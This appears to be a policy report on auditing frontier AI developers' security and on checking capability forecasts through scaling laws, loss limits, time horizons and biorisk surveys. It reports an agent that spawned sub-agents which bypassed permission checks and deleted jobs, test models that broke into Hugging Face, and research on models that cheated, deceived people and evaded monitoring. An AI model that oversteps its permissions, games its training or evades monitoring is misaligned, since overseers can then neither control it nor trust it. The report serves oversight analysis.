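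Several failures began at suppliers. OpenAI disclosed in November 2025 that an attacker had taken some of its business customers' names, email addresses and other details from Mixpanel, an analytics company. In April 2026, contractors at vendors working for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to its models. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not generally released. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of finding out, and reported that nobody had reached the weights. An audit of either developer might have checked whether the developer reviewed its suppliers' security, but the audit would have covered these flaws only if the auditor had also examined the suppliers' systems.

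A breach at OpenCode, a coding tool that works with several companies' models, happened further from the developers' own systems. Poireault (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, reports that it may have exposed users' keys to those companies' services. An audit of the three developers would probably not have covered the breach, because users had given their keys to OpenCode.

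Insiders are a separate risk. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he took trade secrets about its Grok models. An auditor could have tested whether xAI restricted and logged access to such files, but not whether an employee with a legitimate reason to read them would misuse them.

Two of Anthropic's failures would have been easy for an auditor to overlook. For eleven months, the filters that should have blocked dangerous biology requests were off for feedback workers employed by vendors. The setting that turned the filters off also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught, so an auditor who read only those records would have found nothing wrong. In the other case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't log gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted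 a large number of jobs, which staff discovered when they saw the jobs were missing.

To catch such gaps, an auditor would need to start from a full list of accounts and systems and check that each one appears in the logs, because a sample taken from the logs would miss anything they leave out. Slow detection isn't unique to Anthropic. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff took several days to notice that models in an internal test had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026.

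None of this shows that frontier weights have been safe. RAND notes that the most capable attackers often go unnoticed for years and states rarely reveal their operations. The public record is therefore better evidence about carelessness by suppliers than about attacks by intelligence agencies.

Security can also change quickly enough to make an audit out of date. In early April 2026 Anthropic concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights, and set its clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An audit that ended in March would have described a noticeably weaker system than the one in place by August. Security can also weaken after an audit, for example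 when a developer moves into a new data centre before its controls are ready. A provider could ask for an audit shortly before the training run and ask to be told promptly of any major change after the audit.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Developers have good reason not to publish everything. A list of unmonitored systems would show a thief where to start, and RAND's SL4 includes keeping sensitive details of the security system secret. But companies already publish a summary of ordinary audits and keep the details confidential, much as Belfield suggests. A SOC 2 report goes to customers and others who need it, usually under a confidentiality agreement, while anyone can read a shorter version called SOC 3.

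Anthropic's reports divide the information in a similar way. The public version of the August report lists the ten controls on weights but withholds caveats about six of them, without saying which six. It also leaves out specific ways to disable the monitoring, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. Withholding these details seems reasonable, but it means the public can't tell whether a caveat is trivial or makes a control almost useless.

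Someone outside the company therefore needs to read the full version. If the provider sells competing models, an independent auditor could read it and give the provider only the scope, the dates and an answer for each agreed control. The auditor could report that a control failed without explaining how to exploit the failure. The developer could also publish which attackers it doesn't claim to stop, as Anthropic does. The provider would then know what the developer's claim leaves out, and a foreign intelligence agency would learn little it didn't already suspect.

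## Experiments on predicting a large model from smaller ones

Capability forecasts are harder to check than security controls, but researchers have run many experiments on how well small models predict a larger one. Researchers can forecast the larger model's pretraining loss quite accurately, but its scores on particular tests are much harder to predict. Almost none of this work covers the tests developers use for capability thresholds.

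### From compute to loss to a score

Researchers fit the scaling law to the final losses of trial models that share a recipe, meaning the model's design, its data and the rules for adjusting settings as the model grows. Such a series of models, each trained with more compute than the last, is often called a ladder. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, use a version of the standard formula:

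L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C. E is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how much compute the developer uses, because no model can predict text perfectly. The rest is the reducible loss, and α determines how quickly it shrinks as compute increases. If α is 0.15, using ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by about 29%.

Forecasting a test score usually takes another step, which *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes. Researchers fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the small models' losses and scores, then read off the score at the large model's predicted loss. For a test scored from 0 to 100%, a simple version is:

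score = 1 / (1 + e^(s × (L − m)))

Here s is the steepness of the curve and m is the loss at which a model scores 50%.

As an invented example, suppose a developer has trained models with up to 10²⁴ FLOP and wants to forecast one at 10²⁶. At 10²⁴, the loss is 2.2, made up of an irreducible loss E of 1.7 and a reducible loss of 0.5. If the exponent α is 0.15, the larger model's loss will be about 1.95. If α is 0.13, it will be about 1.975, or about 1% higher. If the curve that converts loss to a score has a midpoint of 1.95 and a steepness of 40, that difference lowers the predicted score from 50% to about 27%. With a steepness of 10, the score would drop only to about 44%.

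An error in E can distort the prediction as much. Suppose the correct values are E = 1.7 and α = 0.15, and the trial models range from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP. A curve with E = 1.6 and α = 0.131 stays within about 0.005 of the correct losses over that range, so a little noise could hide the difference. At 10²⁶ FLOP, however, that curve predicts a loss of 1.928 and a score of about 71%.

### Forecasts registered in advance

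The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code, using models trained with at most 1/10,000 of the compute. The prediction was very close. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming exercises, using models trained with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. It registered these predictions before training ended, using only information available before training began.

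OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of its coding forecast because it is difficult to fit a trend when small models almost never succeed. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and published a graph for the third-easiest. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. In a forecast about danger, the hardest problems would matter most, because the worry is usually that a new model will do something its predecessors couldn't. GPT-4 also reversed the trend on a reasoning test called Hindsight Neglect, where larger models had previously done worse than smaller ones.

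Outsiders could not repeat the calculation because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data, and its graphs showed compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. The company said it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before starting future large training runs.

Marin, an open research project, has published forecasts that outsiders can check more easily. FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a copy of Marin's description of its Delphi models, reports that Marin registered a forecast for the largest one, which took 10²³ FLOP. The final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, which used 1/300 of the run's compute. In the invented example, an error of that size would move the score by about four points if the developer knew the rest of the curve exactly. Marin has released the smaller models, so others can refit the curve.

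*Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 Marin registered a forecast loss of 2.252 for another 10²³ FLOP run before launching it, and that the model achieved a lower loss. A developer would be pleased with this result, but a compute provider might be less so, since a lower loss than forecast probably means a more capable model than forecast.

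### Abilities that appear suddenly

Forecasting a score is hardest when small models show no sign of the ability. In 2022 Jason Wei and others used the word "emergent" for abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, that are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly beyond a certain scale. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes their work and a 2023 reply in which Rylan Schaeffer and others argued that the jumps might come from how researchers score the tests.

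Suppose an answer counts only if all ten of its words are correct, and the model gets each word right independently. A model that gets 70% of words right will get about 3% of answers right. At 90% of words, it will get about 35% of answers, and at 97%, about 74%. The model improves steadily, but its score seems to rise suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the more general point that applying a pass mark to a smoothly improving quantity can make the improvement look abrupt.

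*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found sharp increases even in the probability a model gives to each correct word, both during training and between models of different sizes. Scoring therefore doesn't explain every jump, and a developer can't always avoid the problem by forecasting that probability. The paper's experiments also brought out some abilities early by altering a few attention heads, the parts of a model that control which earlier words it draws on. The paper discusses a theory that could reconcile sudden jumps with smooth improvement, in which a model learns each small skill abruptly but its average loss falls smoothly because it learns a great many skills at different times.

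A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all of the reported jumps. Even a jump that comes purely from scoring can matter to a provider if a capability threshold depends on completing a whole task, because a model that gets nine of ten steps right may be harmless when a slightly better one is not. Measuring the individual steps could still give earlier warning.

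### Recent backtests

In a backtest, researchers forecast a finished model's results from models trained with less compute, then compare the forecast with its actual score. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, did this for maths problems that a model must solve by writing out an answer. They used Pythia, a public family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and tried to predict the results of the one trained with the most compute, about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

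Forecasts from compute were useful only when the largest model in the fit used at least about 1% of the target model's compute. The error then levelled off at about 10% of the negative logarithm of the success rate. For a true rate of 20%, that error would give a forecast of about 17% or 23%. On this evidence, a developer planning a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need a trial model of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

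van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, have since found a way to forecast from much smaller models. Their idea is to make a test easier by giving the model hints, such as part of a worked solution, so that even weak models sometimes succeed. They measure each small model at many hint levels and fit one formula to all the results. Leaving out the adjustments for the lowest and highest possible scores, it is:

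score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × log C + b × H + d)))

H is the amount of help, and a, b and d are fitted numbers. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a larger model without hints.

On the Delphi ladder, the small models often couldn't use a written solution, so the researchers blended each model's word choices with those of a stronger model that had seen the solution. Using only models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted the 10²³ FLOP model's score of 25.9% on grade-school maths problems to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models' unaided scores was 13 points too low. Versions of the method that used written solutions also did well across several model families and tests. In the most extreme case, the ordinary curve predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the method's forecast was off by 3 points.

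This is the most promising of the recent results for abilities that small models lack, but it has practical limits. The Delphi forecasts used the average of three training runs at each smaller size. With only one run at most sizes, the mean error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The method also needs a verified solution to every problem. For a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, such solutions might be too dangerous to write down, let alone share with an auditor.

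Two other methods have small errors partly because they are applied after the run has started. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network on the records of 144 public training runs. It predicts a new model's later test scores from its scores over the first 20% of its run and its loss on individual words. Across 66 tests, the mean error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for logistic curves, even though the researchers gave the curves the model's true later losses. The network also predicts a range that should contain 80% of results, and it contained 77.6%.

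*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts each next word of an expert's solution. The researchers used the first 80,000 steps of one model's training to forecast its scores after 1.4 million steps, an 18-fold extrapolation. The average error across ten multiple-choice tests was about 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. However, their method was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests, and all the results came from a single 7-billion-parameter model.

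Neither method can support an attestation on the first day of a run, but both would be more useful for a later update that the developer promises in advance. In a 90-day run, a forecast based on the first 20% would be ready after 18 days, early enough for the provider to ask for more tests or tighter security before the model was finished.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that a provider could use before training to compare a developer's forecast with the scores of existing models. It uses scores from thousands of open models, most of them post-trained, to estimate the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute fall below. At 10²⁴ FLOP, this was about 54% on a set of hard maths problems. If a developer forecast only 10% for a run of that size, the provider could reasonably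 ask the developer why it expected to do so much worse than others had.

Zhang and colleagues fitted these limits to older models and tested them on newer ones. On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the limit was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In maths, newer models kept exceeding the old limit. The researchers compared models only within the range of compute they had already observed, so their results provide little evidence about a frontier run a hundred times larger.

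### Why a good fit can mislead

Other research gives reasons to doubt that a trend in one set of models will continue in another. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores rose and then fell, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy. Small changes in setup could also matter, as one test of common sense had a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

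The 39% figure is based on a somewhat strict criterion, which counts only tests whose scores follow a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. This excludes tests with a clean S-shaped curve, although such a curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat early part. The paper also describes current practice and leaves open whether better methods could make more tests predictable. Even so, a developer can't assume that a method that worked on one test will work on another.

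Multiple-choice scoring can make a model's performance harder to predict from compute. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how a model's probabilities turn into a score. On a set of science questions, the probability assigned to the correct answer was strongly correlated with compute for about 90% of questions. The share fell to about 40% when they measured that probability relative to the other listed answers, and marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

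The score is hard to forecast because a developer has to predict the probability that the larger model will give each wrong answer, as well as the correct one. A small model might give the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, so it gets the question right. A larger model might give them 4% and 5% and get it wrong, even though the correct answer's probability has doubled.

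Forecasts of loss are more reliable but depend on careful tuning of the small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters under many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. They found no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations at each size, a clear one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings, so a series of badly tuned models can mislead developers about how quickly models improve with size.

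Even the well-tuned curves diverged when extended far beyond the data, mostly because estimates of the irreducible loss varied. In a comparison of two model designs, one was better at every size tested. Extrapolation suggested that the other would eventually overtake it if each design had its own irreducible loss, but not if both had the same one. The data were insufficient to determine which assumption was right.

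Changing the recipe can also change the curve itself. Chen and colleagues found that adding layers to a model partway through training made its loss fall faster as compute grew. At about 10²¹ FLOP, an ordinary model needed 1.8 times as much compute to match it, and they project that it would need 2.7 times as much at 10²⁵. If the developer in the invented example fitted its curve and then adopted an improvement equivalent to 2.7 times the compute, the loss would be about 1.916 instead of 1.95 and the score about 80% instead of 50%.

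A fit to one company's models may also transfer poorly to another's. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) fitted formulas to versions of two Llama 2 models and tested the formulas on five other models. Predictions for a larger Llama 2 model were off by at most about 3 points. Most predictions for models from other families were within 7 points, but one model scored 26 points higher than predicted on common-sense questions. A developer's own series of smaller models is therefore better evidence than a curve fitted to its competitors' models.

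### From public benchmarks to a frontier run

Most of these experiments keep the training recipe fixed, whereas developers usually change it from one generation to the next. They use open models far smaller than frontier models. The largest Delphi model was trained with about 1/3,000 of the compute of a 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP run. The experiments also rely on public tests of maths, science or common sense, and none was used to forecast how much a model would help a novice make a weapon or how well it would carry out a long cyberattack.

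Many of the experiments also stop before post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that models without post-training were close to the limit on tests of knowledge, but far below it on hard maths and following instructions. A forecast based on pretraining alone could therefore be fairly good for tests of knowledge but much too low for the other two.

Backtests may also make methods look better than they are, because researchers know the answer and can adjust a method until it works. But frontier developers have much better ladders than outside researchers. Of the five model families in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, only Delphi was a ladder built from one data recipe, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of their error came from irregularities in the other four. Companies may forecast their own models more accurately than the published work suggests, but a provider has no reason to assume this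 unless the companies show their results.

### What a developer would have to file

For a provider or auditor to check a forecast later, the developer would have to file more than a predicted number before the run.

| Item | What to file | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Trial models | Compute, loss and scores for every model in the ladder, including failures | Leaving out results that spoil the trend |
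| Fit | The formula, fitted values and code | Changing the method after seeing the result |
| Recipe | All planned differences between the trial models and the large one | Inventing an excuse for a miss |
| Interval | A range and the probability that the result will fall inside it | Calling any result close enough |
| Test set | The text for measuring loss, the test questions, the marking rules, and the tools and attempts allowed | Switching to a more convenient test |
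| Version and date | Which copy of the model counts, and when the test will take place | Choosing the copy that best matches the forecast |

To keep the details confidential, the developer could give the files to an independent auditor and give the provider only a digital fingerprint of each file, which would reveal any later change. The auditor could repeat the fit and retrain one of the smaller models to check the reported loss. A trial run of 10²⁰ FLOP would take about three days on one chip running at 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the trial models were trained on the provider's chips, its records could also confirm roughly how much compute the training used.

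In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi show that ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow when a forecast goes beyond the compute range of the fitted models. Even a sensible interval for loss can leave the score very uncertain. In the invented example, a loss between 1.92 and 1.98 corresponds to a score between 77% and 23%, before allowing for any error in the logistic curve.

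The test adds noise, especially when it is too expensive to repeat often. *Hinted Scaling Laws* estimates that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack exercise costs about $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. If a model succeeds half the time, a success rate measured from ten attempts has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. A developer that filed a narrow predicted range for such a test would be either overconfident or relying on something other than a scaling law.

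The provider could make the loss forecast more useful by having the developer promise that, if the loss fell below the filed range during or after pretraining, it would tell the provider and test for dangerous capabilities earlier than planned. This would work even if the provider didn't know exactly what the lower loss meant, because a loss below the range would show that the model was turning out better than the developer had expected.

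## How forecasts of capability compared with the models that followed

A provider deciding how far to trust a forecast has little public record of how earlier forecasts for frontier models turned out. Developers rarely publish their models' losses, and most of the forecasts that outsiders can score came from trend lines or surveys, not from the companies.

### OpenAI's loss series

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledges that the numbers show competitors more clearly where the company stands, but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this.

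The numbers are log-perplexities, another name for the same loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over the test text. GPT-4's was about 0.91, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the correct token. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) also lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At 0.76, the typical probability is about 47%.

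OpenAI measured the losses on code from its own private codebase. According to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on that model, OpenAI staff had earlier called this their best held-out test, one that uses text no model saw in training. The code's secrecy makes it a good test but also prevents outsiders from repeating the measurement.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, fitted two straight lines to the series of 13 models, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ratio could be anywhere from four to ten, depending on how one fits the lines.

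A forecast fitted to 2022–2025 would have missed almost all of the drop in loss during the nine months after the break. The old trend implies a drop of about 0.017 over that period, and the new one about 0.117. At the old rate, the larger drop would have taken more than five years, so a provider relying on the earlier trend would not have expected the loss OpenAI reached in November 2026 until about 2031.

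OpenAI may still have predicted each of its 2026 losses accurately. The old line extends losses over calendar time, whereas a developer forecasts a particular run from its own trial models. OpenAI's series includes no forecasts to compare with the results. Raschka would also like to see the losses plotted against training compute. Without that chart, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

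### Why the loss may have fallen faster

Under an ordinary scaling law, each drop in loss takes more compute than the last, so if compute grows steadily, loss should fall more and more slowly. Something other than compute must have changed, either in the models or in the measurement.

The most mundane explanation is that OpenAI was catching up after a delay. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied the accumulated research, then used computing power it had previously been unable to exploit. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat", and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out.

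Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), takes the data as further evidence that AI progress itself is accelerating and will probably continue to. The two explanations imply different trends for 2027. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the decline should slow once the backlog runs out. If the cause is lasting improvements in research, perhaps with AI doing more of the work, the decline could continue at the new rate. Thirteen models are too few to show which explanation is right.

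The break could also be partly an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that newer models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published numbers may not correct for that. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* makes the first concern look smaller. It measured 19 open models on code, web text and a mixture of other data, and found that the choice of text hardly changed the results. But those were other companies' models, and OpenAI admits that it tests on a small amount of text.

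Broader measures of ability show no matching break. These include the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, and a similar index from METR. METR offered a possible explanation in a research note of December 5, which Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as a long chain of reasoning before an answer, and progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely moves. OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much they relied on this skill and how much on lower loss. METR reviews its notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

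Earlier history fits the idea. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet the best models' ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* found that this reflected a speed-up at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

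A provider that wants to know how unusual a new model will be would need to forecast both loss and the capability indices, because forecasting from loss alone would have missed the change in 2024 and watching only the indices would have missed the change in 2026.

### A common limit on loss

Pachocki wants to use loss for safety as well as forecasting. He proposes that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone.

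Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit doesn't become obsolete as algorithms improve, because it still applies to a developer that reaches the same loss with less compute. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who prefers loss to compute for this reason but isn't sure it is exactly the right measure.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's article on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called the article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Each company measures loss on its own data, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights. METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026 than before, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's,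 partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also wants to prevent AI systems from improving their successors without human oversight. But he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) gives examples from Kaplan that compare loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index.

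| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models, on Anthropic's own data | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | As above | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | As above | 140 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

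The second drawback is that developers could manipulate the number. Changes to the training method or the test format could raise the measured loss without weakening the model, so developers could avoid the limit with almost no sacrifice. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to any correct token containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable.

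The third drawback is that the limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) connects this to Anthropic research from November 2025, in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that developers held back by a limit could also use the time to find better training methods.

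Ivanov's 19 models give a rough idea of how much the first drawback matters. At a fixed loss, their ECI scores still rose by about 6.9 points a year, about 52% as fast as the 13.3 points a year for the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A cap on loss could therefore at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models, or would hold under a cap, when developers would put more effort into everything the cap didn't limit.

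Kaplan would keep loss and add three measures: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. The added measures address the first drawback well and reduce the incentive behind the third. However, the first two can't be measured on the day a run begins because they require a trained model. The speedup in research can be measured then, using the models the developer already has, but it is hard to define. If one engineer with an AI model does the work of three, research still may not go three times as fast, because experiments also need chips.

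### Could a developer attest to a loss limit before a run?

A developer can monitor loss throughout pretraining and stop in response, which it cannot do with capability thresholds. It can therefore promise to stop pretraining before the loss on an agreed text falls below 0.70, and keep that promise even if its forecast was wrong.

The developer could also file the loss it predicts from its trial models. Marin's registered forecast for its largest Delphi model missed by 0.2%, which would be an error of about 0.0014 at a loss of 0.70. Even an error ten times as large would be much smaller than the drop OpenAI achieved in 2026. A developer that keeps to its recipe should therefore know before the run whether it is likely to come near the limit.

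Checking the promise would be harder. OpenAI can't hand its private codebase to Anthropic, and a limit measured on each company's own text wouldn't be the same limit for both. An auditor could keep a secret collection of recent text, take copies of the model during the training run, and measure their loss on it. The auditor would have to calculate the loss in a way that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, as Ivanov did, because companies split text differently.

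The auditor would also have to check whether the developer had made the loss look too high, which it would have reason to do under a cap. The usual worry is that a developer has trained on the test, which makes the loss too low. To raise the loss, the developer could take 10% of the probability that its model gives to each token and spread it evenly over the whole vocabulary. The model's first choice would always stay the same, but its measured loss would rise by about 0.1, roughly two thirds of the difference between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76. An auditor with full access could detect and undo this crude change. It would be harder to object if the developer left much of the code out of its pretraining data and trained the model on it later.

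The other half of Pachocki's proposal is a milestone for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, which the developer would either have met or not when the run begins. An auditor could check this only if the parties defined the milestone, for example as the share of deliberately planted sabotage attempts that the developer's monitoring catches. The auditor could run that test on the developer's existing models, though the next model might be better at hiding sabotage. A separate compute figure for reinforcement learning would be even more useful with the limit than without it, because the limit doesn't cover that stage.

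### The time-horizon trend

Loss has no fixed relation to danger. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is closer to what people worry about. It is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5's was 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure METR's David Rein explains in *47* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP.

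METR first estimated that models' time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. It noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but had data from only six models. Later models confirmed the faster growth, and according to *METR Time Horizons*, recent models' horizons have doubled about every 3.5 months, or grown more than tenfold a year. A provider that had planned around the seven-month trend would therefore have underestimated time horizons by a factor of about 3 after one year and about 11 after two.

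METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon anywhere from about two to eleven hours.

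Equal steps along the trend may also not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the trend look faster in the 2-to-30-minute range for a reason that doesn't apply to longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the newest models' abilities are becoming harder to measure.

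### Experts and the virology test

Forecasters often ask experts when there is no long series of results to extend. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

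Most participants expected this after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Their forecasts were off by at least five years, even though their expertise was mostly in the relevant subject.

The same participants estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% with stronger safeguards on models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These estimates are useful for deciding what to worry about, but they are almost impossible to score. A year without such an epidemic is 99.7%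 likely if the annual risk is 0.3% and 98.5% likely if it is 1.5%, so observing such a year favors the lower figure by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.01.

### From a score to a harm

The virology result raises the question of whether novices with o3 could soon do a virologist's work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, had only the internet. The other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, with no instructions beyond the goals.

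Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models gave good step-by-step help with growing cells. In the AI group, 69% completed that task, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. But the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences for the cloning task, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

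So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. A post hoc analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. It is good evidence that matching experts on a written test didn't turn novices into experts in the laboratory, but a poor basis for predicting what a model trained in 2027 will do.

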